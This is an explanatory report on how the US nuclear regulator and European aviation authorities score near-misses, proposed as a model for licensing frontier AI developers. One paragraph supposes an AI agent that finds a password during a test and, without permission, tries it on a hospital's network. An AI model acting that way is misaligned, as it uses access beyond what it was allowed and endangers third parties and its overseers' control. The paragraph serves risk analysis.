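# Scoring Frontier AI Near-Misses with Accident Precursor Analysis

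## What an accident precursor is, and why a license might depend on one

Accident precursor analysis rates an event that did little or no harm by how likely it was to have become an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, began work on the method in 1979 and still applies it, using models of how each plant can fail. European aviation rates events similarly, by weighing the safeguards that remained between an event and a crash. A regulator of advanced artificial intelligence could use the same idea. It would see many events in which a safeguard failed or a system did something unauthorized, but no one was harmed. It would have to decide which of these events called a developer's license to operate into question.

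The reactor case that best explains the method happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977. A false signal closed a valve that fed water to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. A relief valve, which lets excess pressure out of the cooling circuit, then opened nine times in rapid succession and stuck open. An open relief valve drains cooling water, and without water the fuel overheats. The reactor shut down and its core was not damaged.

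Eighteen months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the same kind of valve stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. Coolant equal to more than a third of the system's capacity escaped in the first 100 minutes, and the core was severely damaged. The accident would have remained minor if the valve had closed, if the operators had noticed and shut the backup valve, or if they had left the emergency injection pumps running.

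### Outcome and closeness

How close an event came to disaster is the probability that the remaining safeguards would fail too, given what had already gone wrong. An analyst can estimate that probability even when the event caused no harm. Ranking these two events by harm would put Three Mile Island at the top and leave Davis-Besse off the list, because harm reflects only how each event happened to turn out.

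A kitchen fire shows the parts of such an estimate. A pan of oil catches fire late at night, and the cook smothers it with a lid. The fire in the pan is the *initiating event*, which is what the safety measures must respond to. The lid, the cook and the smoke alarm are *barriers*, meaning any device, procedure or person that can stop an event from becoming an accident. The accident they are meant to prevent, a sleeping family trapped by fire, is the *end state*. Suppose the smoke alarm's battery had died in the spring and nobody noticed. That is a *degraded condition*, a period when a safety measure would not have worked if needed, whether or not it was needed. The *exposure period* is the time from when the battery died until it was replaced.

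This can be turned into a score with some invented numbers. Suppose the cook fails to smother a pan fire one time in 20, and a working alarm fails to wake the family one time in 50. With a good battery, the chance that the pan fire ends with the family trapped is 1/20 × 1/50, or one in 1,000, provided that no single cause disables both barriers. With a dead battery, it is one in 20. The only damage on both nights is a scorched pan, but the fire was fifty times more likely to reach the end state on the night with the dead battery.

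Both nights were *near-misses*, events that could have led to serious harm but did not. A near-miss becomes a *precursor* only when its score passes a threshold set in advance, which for a reactor is ordinarily a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. Usage varies outside the nuclear industry. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) deliberately uses a broader definition that includes any condition, event or sequence that precedes and leads up to an accident. The narrower definition suits a regulator better because it separates the events that need action from the many more that need only a record.

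Real scores spread widely among events with the same harmless ending. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists every event to which the agency has given a core damage probability of at least one in 1,000:

| Event | What happened | Estimated probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, March 1975 | An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that cut power to safety systems | 0.4 |
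| Rancho Seco, March 1978 | Instruments falsely showed enough water in a steam generator, operators were slow to add more, and it boiled dry | 0.3 |
| Three Mile Island 2, April 1978 | Relief valves on the steam lines did not reseat at the correct pressure | 0.006 |
| Davis-Besse, September 1977 | A relief valve on the cooling circuit stuck open | 0.001 |

None of the four damaged a core. The 1979 accident is not on the agency's list because it reached the end state, core damage, so there is no need to estimate how close it came.

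Davis-Besse only just qualifies, although it is the event most like the accident that followed. A score of one in 1,000 means that if the same failures occurred a thousand times at that plant, about one would end in core damage. The score does not measure how often the same valve would stick at other plants, or whether operators elsewhere would read their instruments correctly. Someone has to draw those lessons from the event separately. In 1977, the NRC had no program for calculating scores, so nobody had one to act on.

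### How precursor analysis began

The recommendation to create such a program came before the accident. In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, which tried to calculate the overall probability of reactor accidents by tracing how individual failures could combine. Two years later the agency asked an outside group under H. W. Lewis, known as the Lewis Committee, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound but had much less confidence in the numbers. They could not say whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain it understated the margins of error.

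The study had identified small leaks, operating upsets and human error as important contributors to risk, and the committee complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect this. The accident at Three Mile Island six months later involved all three. The committee also urged the agency to make more use of operating experience and to apply the study's kind of analysis, with peer review, to potentially significant sequences and precursors as they appeared.

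After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a special inquiry. Its report, known as the Rogovin Report, concluded that both the utilities and the NRC had to evaluate operating experience systematically across the whole industry. The NRC traces its Accident Sequence Precursor Program to these two documents. Work on the program had started on 15 June 1979, less than three months after the accident and before the inquiry published its report.

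The first results came out in June 1982. Novak attached a summary of them to *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*. Two contractors, J. W. Minarick and C. A. Kukielka, had screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. They kept a report if a needed safety function had failed outright, if more than one had degraded, or if the initiating event was unusual, such as a total loss of outside power. That left 529 reports for detailed review. They classed 169 of these as precursors and 52 as significant.

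In the year the precursor results were first published, Novak, an official in the NRC's licensing division, sent them to the appeal board that dealt with Rancho Seco's license. He noted that the study put the probability of a severe accident much higher than earlier work had, but that it was a contractor's assessment and not an NRC position. He added that changes the NRC had since required at the plants should remove about 85 percent of the risk the study described. The board received the scores as background information and had no rule for how to use them.

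When the NRC moved its precursor program to its research office in 1998, the Commission directed that the assessment of operating events remain independent of licensing. Opening a license review because of a precursor score would therefore tie the two more closely than the NRC, which invented the method, did.

### What a frontier AI license would be

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer would need a frontier AI license from a public authority before training or deploying such a model. In a license review, the authority would formally re-examine the license and might leave it unchanged, add conditions, suspend it or revoke it.

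A license differs from weaker duties in that an authority can withdraw the permission to operate. A developer can register with a government office, publish a safety plan and report its incidents without anyone having granted it that permission. A law in force in late 2026 therefore counts as licensing only if it gives an authority the power to withdraw permission. The case for scoring holds either way, since an authority with lesser powers, such as ordering an inspection, would also need to know which events warranted their use.

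For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) might find a password during a test and, without permission, try it on a hospital's network, where a second login check blocks the attempt. The attempt is the initiating event, and the login check is a barrier that the developer neither built nor controls. If the developer's own monitoring had been off that week, that would be a degraded condition. Because the attempt caused no harm, a regulator who looks only at harm would have nothing to examine.

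Waiting for an accident to examine is a poor policy when accidents are rare and very large, because the first one may do irreversible damage. It is more defensible when accidents are frequent and small, because the regulator can count them and correct course. The National Academy of Engineering committee points out that precursors are far more plentiful than accidents, so they reduce the uncertainty about how likely an accident is. They can also reveal ways of failing that no one had included in a risk model. The Concorde crash in Paris and the Paddington train collision in London both followed near-misses that contained parts of the eventual accident.

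Reviewing a plant's license after every report would also fail. The 19,400 reports that the NRC's contractors screened averaged more than 1,700 a year, compared with fewer than five significant precursors a year. If each report had triggered a review, every license would have been under review almost permanently, and the public could not have used the reviews to tell which plants were dangerous.

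The line between these extremes is hard to place. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned that dangerous events, especially unanticipated ones, go unreported if the reporting threshold is too high or too exactly worded, and that a threshold set too low produces so many false alarms that people stop taking the system seriously. The committee added that a precise definition of a reportable precursor may be impossible for a technology that is new, immature or lacking quantitative risk analyses. Frontier AI fits that description, which is a serious objection to copying the whole nuclear method. As a partial remedy, the committee proposed letting people report unexpected events they judge to be severe, even when those events match no definition.

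### Calls for AI near-miss reporting

Near-misses can be scored only if someone reports them. In 2023 Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued that existing catalogs of AI incidents rely on the media, which report harm after it has happened. He proposed giving those who develop, design and deploy AI systems incentives to report near-misses too, through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive scheme modeled on aviation's.

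Judging by its abstract, that proposal covers collecting reports and learning from how people averted harm. A further step would be to rank the reports by conditional probability, the chance of an accident given what had already gone wrong. *Modeling Dynamic Risk Perception Using Large Language Model (LLM) Agents* (2025) does estimate such probabilities, but for chemical accidents, with AI as the assessor. One language model agent extracted the precursors from 90 accident reports, and a second estimated the chance of a major accident as each precursor came to light. The estimate rose by about 8 percent per precursor on average. Because the reports came from investigations of incidents that had already happened, the study cannot show how well such a model would rate events that stopped short of an accident.

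The aviation model is also hard to combine with a license review. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes the American version, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA manages and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds. To encourage candor, the FAA will not suspend the certificate (license) of a pilot who reports a possible infraction, though the pilot may still face a penalty. Tamuz argues that people have less reason to disclose when an organization uses the same data to find precursors and to discipline people. An AI developer would have the same disincentive if it knew a candid report could lead to the loss of its license. Nuclear regulation instead imposes a legal duty on reactor license holders to report specified events.

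Removing the threat has a drawback, because the staff of the aviation system can advise the FAA but cannot order changes. They noticed from pilots' reports that skilled crews had nearly lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when following at the prescribed distance. According to Tamuz, the finding did not reach the officials who could have acted on it, and they took no corrective action until wake turbulence had contributed to several accidents.

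## How the NRC scores a reactor event

Scoring starts with the *licensee event reports* that reactor license holders must by law send to the NRC whenever a plant departs from the basis of its license, or a safety function fails or degrades. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, calls compliance "virtually absolute". NRC inspectors stationed permanently at each plant would readily notice a missing report, and the penalties for not reporting are severe. The reports follow a standard format, and NRC staff question the plant about anything unclear. The Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program therefore started with a supply of data that most industries would have to create first.

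### Screening the reports

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, an NRC contractor, check each report against a list of qualitative criteria. Under the current criteria, they keep a report if the reactor tripped (a sudden, unplanned shutdown) and something else went wrong, such as control rods that did not insert. They also keep it if the event was a recognized starting point for core damage, such as a loss of outside power or a ruptured steam generator tube, or if an important safety system could not do its job. Finally, they can keep any event that they judge, from experience, could have led to core damage. They drop about 85 percent of reports at this stage.

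The NRC has changed the criteria as it found gaps in them. According to Sattison, it recognized in the late 1990s that going without one key component for a long time could be dangerous even at a plant with enough spares, and it revised the screening to catch such cases.

An ASP analyst then decides whether each surviving report needs a full analysis. Often a rough calculation is enough. The analyst assumes the component failed completely and for as long as the facts allow, and if the score is still below the threshold, the event is not a precursor. Other cases need no calculation. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes an air pocket workers found in the pipes of an emergency cooling system at the Dresden plant in Illinois. A contractor concluded that the system would have run anyway, so the plant had not lost a safety function. At the Hatch plant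 in Georgia, a false signal shut off the same type of system for about four hours. The plant's operating rules allow it to be out for 14 days, so the analyst dropped that event as well.

When NRC inspectors trace a degraded condition to a failing by the licensee, they rate the finding's risk by color. The ASP analyst can adopt that rating unless the reactor tripped or the inspectors left out another failure that overlapped with this one. The ASP Program also scores events that were not the licensee's fault, which inspectors do not rate. For example, when a backup diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, inspectors provisionally blamed the licensee but then concluded that they could not, which left the event without a final risk estimate. An ASP analyst calculated one, and the failure became a precursor at both of the site's reactors, with scores of 10 in a million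 and 5 in a million.

### Event trees and fault trees

For a full analysis, the analyst needs a model of how that particular plant can fail. The model is a large set of linked diagrams. An *event tree* starts from an initiating event, such as the loss of the pumps that feed water to the steam generators, and branches at each safety function that should respond, according to whether it works or fails. Each path through the tree is one possible course of events and ends with either a safe reactor or a damaged core.

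A *fault tree* gives the probability of failure at one of those branches. It starts from a failure such as "backup cooling does not work" and traces it to the pumps, valves, power supplies and human errors that could cause it. It also shows which of these could cause the failure alone and which would have to fail together.

Smith, Kelly and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Assessment in Event Evaluation*, a training course for NRC analysts, use a model small enough to write on one line:

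Core damage = IE and [(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C) or D]

IE is the initiating event, and A, B, C and D are component failures. The course does not specify the components, but A, B and C could be the failures of three cooling pumps, two of which must run, and D the failure of a control circuit they share. Core damage then requires the initiating event plus the failure of either any two pumps or the circuit.

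The NRC's real models use the same logic but are much larger. The generic model that Smith and colleagues use for exercises has 29 event trees, 250 fault trees and 3,689 basic events, such as a particular pump failing to start. The program's first analysts had just one set of event trees for each of the two American reactor designs. The trees covered only four initiating events, and for some events the analysts had to draw a new tree.

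Events that did not fit the models could go unscored. For 1990, Sattison counts 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that analysts found impractical to score or knew too little about. The NRC began using models with plant-specific fault trees for the events of 1994, and it left no events from 1997 unscored for these reasons.

### Fitting the event into the model

The analyst next changes the model to match the plant as it was during the event. Under the NRC's handbook for this work, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), if a component needed repair or replacement before it could work again, the analyst generally sets its failure to "true", which makes it certain. If the component had only weakened, the analyst can raise its probability of failure instead.

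Analysts leave a fault out of the model if it would not have stopped the component from doing its job, even if it broke the plant's rules. In the handbook's example, a diesel generator is required to start and take up its load within 10 seconds but takes 20. The plant may have to report this as a failure, but the analyst does not model it as one if 20 seconds would have been soon enough. When the severity of a failure is unclear, analysts tend to assume the worst, and they should state that assumption if it greatly affects the score.

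The analyst gives components that worked during the event their ordinary probability of failure. If the analyst treated every success as certain, every event that stopped short of core damage would score zero.

The analyst also reconsiders components identical to the failed one, since whatever disabled it may have affected them too. For the first estimate, the analyst assumes the crew does not repair or work around the failures. The analyst then considers what the crew could realistically have done in time, adds it to the model and recalculates.

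### The two formulas

The choice of formula depends on whether anything called on the safety systems. If an initiating event occurred, the score is the *conditional core damage probability* (CCDP):

CCDP = P(core damage | initiating event = true, observed failures = true)

The vertical bar means "given". In the one-line model, suppose the initiating event occurs while pump C is broken. Losing any one of A, B or D is then enough to damage the core. Smith and colleagues give these failures probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.005, far higher than those of real safety equipment. The sum is 0.305, but it overcounts cases in which several components fail together. Correcting for this gives a CCDP of 0.284.

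If nothing called on the safety systems, the score is the increase in core damage probability over the exposure period, written ΔCDP:

ΔCDP = P(core damage | observed failures = true) − P(core damage | plant in its normal state)

Both probabilities cover the same exposure period. Suppose pump C is broken for 30 days and the initiating event has a 1 percent chance of occurring in that time. The probability of core damage is 0.00284, compared with 0.00038 for a plant in its normal state, in which pump C fails one time in 20. The ΔCDP is the difference, about 0.0025. The score would be more than a hundred times higher if an initiating event happened while the pump was broken.

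When a reactor trips while equipment is degraded, the analyst should do both calculations and report the higher result. The two scores share a scale, although Smith and colleagues point out that ΔCDP is a difference between two probabilities and not itself a probability. It would be negative if a change made the plant safer.

Plant models often express risk as a core damage *frequency*, the expected number of core damage accidents per year. When the numbers are small, multiplying a frequency by a length of time gives nearly the same answer as calculating the probability exactly. This provides a shortcut:

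ΔCDP ≈ (degraded core damage frequency − baseline core damage frequency) × exposure period

A hypothetical plant has a baseline core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year. One of its diesel generators is out of service for 94 days, which raises the frequency to 5 in 100,000 per year during that time. Multiplying the increase of 4 in 100,000 per year by 94 days, or about 0.26 of a year, gives a ΔCDP of about 1 in 100,000.

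### Working out the exposure period

The score for a degraded condition is proportional to the exposure period, which is often uncertain. Much safety equipment stands idle between tests, so a failed test shows that a component is broken but not when it broke. If the component probably broke at the end of its last successful run, or if nobody can identify the cause, the NRC counts the whole interval since that run. If the component deteriorated gradually, for example through corrosion, and nobody can date the failure, the NRC counts half the interval. In both cases it normally adds the repair time.

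For the invented plant, counting half the interval would roughly halve the score, to 5 in a million. An error of that size rarely matters because the scale's thresholds are at least ten times apart, but it could put an event near a threshold on the wrong side of it.

Equipment can also pass its tests while being unfit for an emergency. The handbook describes a component that ran for four hours in each monthly test from January until it broke down during the test at the end of September. In an emergency, it would have had to run for 24 hours. The analyst counts back from the breakdown until the test runs add up to 24 hours, which goes back six months. The component could not have completed an emergency run during those six months.

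The NRC usually counts no more than one year of a design flaw's duration, even if the flaw has existed since the plant was built. Analysts should mention the full duration in words, but it does not raise the score.

A very short exposure can keep the ΔCDP low even when the failure is serious. In May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar 2, a reactor in Tennessee, closed the wrong valve and disabled one half of a cooling system while the other half was out for maintenance, then reopened the valve four minutes later. Inspectors judged the safety significance very low, and the event was not a precursor. Four minutes is less than a hundred-thousandth of a year, so even if the core damage frequency had jumped to one in ten per year during that time, the ΔCDP would have been below one in a million.

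### Windowed events

The NRC uses the term *windowed event* for a period when two or more safety systems are unavailable at the same time. In one of its examples, an emergency diesel generator fails its monthly test, and engineers find that it could not have worked since the previous test. During that month, the plant had taken a second, independent diesel generator out of service for five days of planned maintenance. Nobody knew at the time that both generators were unavailable for those five days.

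An example with invented numbers shows why the overlap matters. As before, the baseline frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year and rises to 5 in 100,000 with one generator out. Losing both is assumed to raise it to 1 in 1,000. The 25 days with one generator out add about 3 in a million to the score, and the five days with both out add about 14 in a million. An analyst who missed the overlap would score the whole month at about 3 in a million, a fifth of the correct figure.

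Inspectors could easily miss the overlap with planned maintenance, because they rate each of the licensee's failings separately and the maintenance was not a failing. ASP analysts look for overlaps by searching the plant's other reports, going back no more than a year. They must avoid counting maintenance twice, since the plant model already includes the ordinary chance that a generator is out for maintenance.

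The search can miss overlaps between failures of single components, because plants usually do not have to report such a failure when other components can do the same job. Analysts try to find these overlaps by reading inspection reports and talking to the NRC's regional staff. If a later report reveals an overlap after an analysis is finished, the NRC considers the overlap when it analyzes the later report but does not redo the finished analysis.

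### The thresholds and their exception

The NRC's public page on the method, *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, defines two categories above the ordinary precursor threshold of one in a million (10⁻⁶). The threshold is 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for an *important* precursor and 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) for a *significant* one. The agency includes significant precursors in its annual reports to Congress, among them the report on abnormal occurrences. For fiscal year 2025, the NRC found no event at a commercial nuclear power plant that met the criteria for that report. The most recent significant precursor was at Davis-Besse in 2002.

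The one-in-a-million threshold always applies to degraded conditions. For initiating events, the threshold may be higher, depending on the plant. The analyst looks up two scores for the plant, one for permanently losing its normal supply of feedwater and one for permanently losing the condenser that normally carries away its heat. Both scores assume that all the plant's safety equipment works. If the higher score is above one in a million, it becomes the threshold for initiating events at that plant.

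An event at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shows the effect. On 21 March 2024, a main transformer failed and caught fire, and the reactor tripped. The fire damaged a second transformer, so some of the safety equipment lost outside power and a diesel generator had to supply it. The feedwater controls then switched to manual, and too much water flowed in before the operators reduced the flow. The reactor cooled and lost pressure until the drop triggered a signal for emergency injection, but the pressure recovered before the pumps injected any water. The fire brigade took 41 minutes to put out the fire.

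An analyst calculated a CCDP of 6 in a million. Waterford's threshold for initiating events is 18 in a million, so the fire was not a precursor, though a degraded condition with the same score would have been one.

Since 1988, the exception has used a higher threshold to keep routine reactor trips, in which all the safety equipment works, out of the count. But the threshold is highest at the plants least able to withstand a loss of feedwater or of the condenser, so an event at one of these plants can be more dangerous than a precursor elsewhere and still not count as one.

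### Second review and the licensee's comments

A second analyst reviews every event that passes the initial screening, including those dismissed after a rough calculation. The branch head also reviews each one and sometimes acts as the second analyst. If the score is above the threshold, division managers review it as well.

The NRC then sends the analysis to the licensee, which has 30 days to comment on the assumptions and the result. Licensees have been able to comment since the analyses of 1992 events. They know their equipment better than the NRC does and can point out a backup pump or a procedure that the analyst overlooked. They also have an interest in a lower score, but the NRC makes the final decision. It publishes its detailed analyses, including those that scored below the threshold, so outsiders can check the assumptions. The licensee receives the final version to consider in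 its own program for learning from experience.

Because ASP scoring takes time, the NRC responds to an event before the score is ready. Within several days of the notification, its staff make a quicker estimate with the same plant models and use it to help decide how large an inspection to carry out. The ASP analyst later works from the inspection results and often has to revise the assumptions behind the first estimate. If an event looks likely to be a significant precursor, both groups work with the staff who rate inspection findings to reach an answer sooner.

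### The results for 2024

Plants submitted 165 reports in 2024. The initial screening removed 141 and left 24 potential precursors. Eight of those 24 led to nine precursors, because one report from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania covered a diesel generator failure that counted at both reactors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection at Waterford, for which the plant had submitted no report.

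| Reactor | What happened | Exposure period | Score per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catawba 2 | A controller failed on the fan that ventilates a diesel generator room | 274 days | 1 to 10 |
| Browns Ferry 2 | A broken disc put an emergency cooling system out of action | 92 days | 1 to 10 |
| Susquehanna 1 and 2 (two precursors) | A part failed in a diesel generator | 96 days | 1 to 10 each |
| North Anna 2 | A diesel generator failed during a test | 93 days | 1 to 10 |
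| FitzPatrick | A diesel generator leaked oil through a failed gasket | 195 days | 1 to 10 |
| South Texas 2, May | The reactor tripped and two of three diesel generators started | Initiating event | 1 to 10 |
| South Texas 1, July | The plant lost outside power and the reactor tripped | Initiating event | 4 |
| Waterford, October | A diesel generator failed a 24-hour test | 94 days | At least 1 (preliminary) |
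| South Texas 1, October | A relief valve on the cooling circuit was inoperable | 1 year | 3 (preliminary) |

The ranges come from the inspectors' ratings, which the program adopts without calculating a more exact figure. Eight of the ten precursors were degraded conditions, and six of those involved a diesel generator or the fan that ventilates its room. Most of them had no signs visible to an outsider. Waterford's diesel generator failure during a test in October counted as a precursor, but its transformer fire in March did not.

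Compliance in the industry is nearly perfect, but the inspection that found the generator problem also shows that a plant can follow the reporting rules exactly and still have a precursor that no report describes.

The annual results appear several months after the year they cover. Hunter published the 2024 results in April 2025, and the NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026.

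### The top of the scale

The two highest scores in the program's records are 0.4 for Browns Ferry in 1975 and 0.3 for Rancho Seco in 1978. At Browns Ferry, in Alabama, a fire started by a candle burned through control cables for two reactors. Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems, and its operators could no longer monitor the core's power. They shut the reactor down by hand. To cool it, they opened relief valves remotely and pumped in water using a booster pump from the ordinary water supply and the small pumps that serve the control rods.

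At Rancho Seco, in California, a power supply failure disabled a set of instruments, which cut off the main feedwater and tripped the reactor. Emergency feedwater could have taken over, but the operators did not promptly open the valves to let it in because they were misled by other instruments that had drifted.

Several degraded conditions from the same decade scored 0.03. In May 1974, operators at Turkey Point 3 in Florida tested all three emergency feedwater pumps while the reactor was running, and none started. No event had required the pumps, but a loss of the main feedwater while they were broken would have left the plant in serious trouble.

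The difference between 0.4 and 0.3 deserves little weight, because the first analysts scored the events of 1969 to 1979 with generic event trees that, Sattison writes, the program acknowledged were less than adequate. But both scores are about a hundred thousand times the few millionths typical of 2024, a gap far too large for differences between models to explain.

As of July 2024, most of the NRC's models still left out fires and floods inside the plant, although the NRC had added earthquakes to all of them by the end of 2017 and began to include high winds in 2020. If a fire trips a reactor, an analyst can score that event. But to judge how much a broken pump would have mattered in a fire that did not happen, the analyst often has to rely on the plant's own studies, some of which date from the mid-1990s.

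## How aviation scores an event by the barriers that remained

The NRC's method depends on a detailed model of each plant, whereas European aviation authorities rate events with a fixed scorecard instead. An analyst decides what accident the event might have become and which safeguards remained to prevent it, then reads a score from a table.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the scorecard, called the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS). National authorities and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have had to use it since 1 January 2023. The score must reflect the risk an event posed, not its actual outcome.

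The older labels of "accident" and "serious incident" often ranked events in the wrong order of risk. *A New Way to Measure* (Werfelman, 2018) repeats EASA's example of two separate events. In one, two aircraft nearly collide in flight, and in the other, a ground vehicle hits an aircraft and badly damages it. The near-collision carried more risk but counted only as a serious incident, while the ground collision counted as an accident.

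### Choosing the accident

The analyst first picks the type of accident that the event was most likely to have become. The scheme has ten types, which it calls key risk areas:

- a collision in the air
- a collision on the runway
- loss of control in flight ("aircraft upset")
- running off the runway ("excursion")
- fire, smoke or loss of cabin pressure
- damage on the ground
- hitting an obstacle in flight
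- flying into terrain
- other injuries
- a security breach, including a cyberattack

The analyst then uses mainly the aircraft's size to estimate how many people could have died. A large cargo jet counts the same as a passenger jet of its size, even though it carries only a few crew. Any aircraft over a heavily populated area goes into the top group, for more than 100 possible deaths. The estimate therefore describes a standard accident for that aircraft and place, so an airliner with ten people on board scores the same as a full one.

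The accident type and the number of possible deaths together determine a severity letter, from E (minor damage or injuries that are not life-changing) up to X (more than 100 possible deaths). Scores for some accident types are limited, so running off the runway cannot score X, and damage on the ground cannot score higher than M (2 to 19 deaths). Events that could not have led to an accident get an A and a value of zero.

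### Counting the barriers

The analyst next works out how close the event came to that accident. The scheme lists eight barriers in the order they would normally act and gives each a weight. The last column below, which follows from the scheme's rules, shows the best barrier score (9 is the safest) that a near-collision in the air can get if the barrier in that row prevented the collision.

| Barrier | Weight | Best possible barrier score |
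|---|---|---|
| 1. Design and maintenance of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | 9 |
| 2. Planning before the flight | 2 | 6 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 | 5 |
| 4. People noticing the danger and acting on it | 2 | 4 |
| 5. Warning systems, and people's response to them | 3 | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 | 1 |
| 7. Protections that limit the outcome, including luck | 1 | 1 |
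| 8. Low energy (only for ground damage, runway excursions and injuries) | 1 | Not applicable |

The analyst identifies the barrier that stopped the event and ignores the earlier ones, because they did not prevent the accident. The analyst then judges whether each later barrier remained, had failed or did not apply. If the facts are missing, the analyst may assume that a barrier remained or that it failed, and a barrier assumed to have remained counts as much as one known to have worked.

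The analyst adds the weight of the stopping barrier to the weights of the later barriers that remained. The analyst then halves the sum and rounds up to get the barrier score, which ranges from 9 for a sum of 17 or 18 down to 0 when no barrier remained and the accident happened.

### Reading the matrix

The severity letter and the barrier score together make the ERCS score, such as X2 or M5. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* gives each combination a color and a numerical value. The value rises tenfold with every step toward the accident.

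| Severity letter | Possible deaths | Value at 9 | Value at 0 | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | More than 100 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | X0 to X2 | X3, X4 | X5 to X9 |
| S | 20 to 100 | 0.0005 | 500,000 | S0 to S2 | S3, S4 | S5 to S9 |
| M | 2 to 19 | 0.0001 | 100,000 | M0, M1 | M2, M3 | M4 to M9 |
| I | 1 | 0.00001 | 10,000 | I0 | I1, I2 | I3 to I9 |
| E | None | 0.000001 | 1,000 | None | E0, E1 | E2 to E9 |

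Every red score is worth at least 5,000, every yellow score between 50 and 1,000, and every green score 10 or less. These values now put EASA's example in the right order. A near-collision between airliners that only a late recovery prevented scores X1, worth 100,000, while the ground collision scores at most I0, worth 10,000, even though it caused actual damage.

The colors are an optional guide to how urgently to act, and the regulation attaches no licensing consequences to them. In *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a presentation for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), Chakib (2021) recommends investigating red events immediately, considering yellow ones for investigation, and keeping green ones in the database for later analysis.

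### A loss of separation, scored from start to finish

Two 180-seat airliners are flying under radar control and must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The controller sees that their paths conflict but plans the separation poorly, and the instructions do not work. The aircraft come within 3 miles and 300 feet of each other. The controller then gives a correct instruction, both crews follow it, and the aircraft move apart. Their onboard collision avoidance systems should have told the pilots to climb or descend, but never did.

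The outline of this event comes from EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2014/035/R* (2014), which uses it to explain a different method. The seat numbers, the required distances and the ERCS judgments are illustrative.

**Severity.** The likely accident was a collision in the air, and more than 100 people could have died. The letter is X.

The stopping barrier is barrier 4, which has a weight of 2, because the controller noticed the danger and eventually acted effectively. Barriers 1 to 3 come earlier and add nothing to the score.

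The collision avoidance systems should have triggered but did not, so the analyst marks barrier 5, warning systems, as known to have failed, and it adds nothing to the score.

**Late recovery.** If the controller had not acted, the pilots might still have seen each other and turned away. The analyst therefore assumes that barrier 6 remained, which adds 1.

**Protections.** The aircraft might have missed each other by luck, so the analyst assumes that barrier 7 remained and adds another 1. Barrier 8 does not apply to collisions in the air.

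The sum is 4, so the barrier score is 2 and the ERCS score is X2, which is red and worth 10,000. Leaving out luck would lower the sum to 3 but would not change the score. If both aircraft had been eight-seaters, the same judgments would give M2, which is yellow and worth 1,000.

Other judgments matter much more. A second analyst might say the controller's awareness had already failed by the time the aircraft were too close, and treat the correction as a late recovery. A third might have no data from the aircraft and assume that the collision avoidance systems would have worked.

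| Judgment | Weights counted | Score | Value | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller stopped it, and collision avoidance had failed | 2 + 1 + 1 | X2 | 10,000 | Red |
| A late recovery stopped it | 1 + 1 | X1 | 100,000 | Red |
| The controller stopped it, and collision avoidance would have worked | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 | X4 | 100 | Yellow |

The highest value is a thousand times the lowest. X2 and X4 differ because of one missing fact, which an investigator could establish by examining the equipment. More evidence about the flight would not close the gap between X2 and X1, because it comes from how the barriers are worded.

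The ERCS score also does not include distance or speed. If the aircraft had come within half a mile and the analyst had judged the barriers the same way, the score would still have been X2.

### ARMS Event Risk Classification

Airlines and air traffic services were already rating events by other methods when ERCS became compulsory. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (European Commission, 2021) sets a direct conversion for two of these methods, ARMS Event Risk Classification and the Risk Analysis Tool. The conversion takes the severity letter from the type of event and the aircraft's weight group, and the barrier score from the older rating. Authorities can also convert scores from other methods if the result is equivalent.

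ARMS stands for Airline Risk Management Solutions, the industry working group that designed the method. An assessor answers two questions. If the event had become an accident, how severe would the most credible accident have been? How effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that accident?

Chakib defines four answers to the question about barriers. The barriers were *effective* if there was a good safety margin, typically from several sound barriers. They were *limited* if the situation was abnormal and harder to manage but a considerable margin remained. They were *minimal* if some barriers were still in place but together did little. They were *not effective* if the accident happened, or if only luck or exceptional skill prevented it.

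The two answers pick out a cell in a matrix. A draft that ARMS (2008) presented used these values:

| Most credible accident | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Middle severity | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| Least severe | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| No accident likely | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

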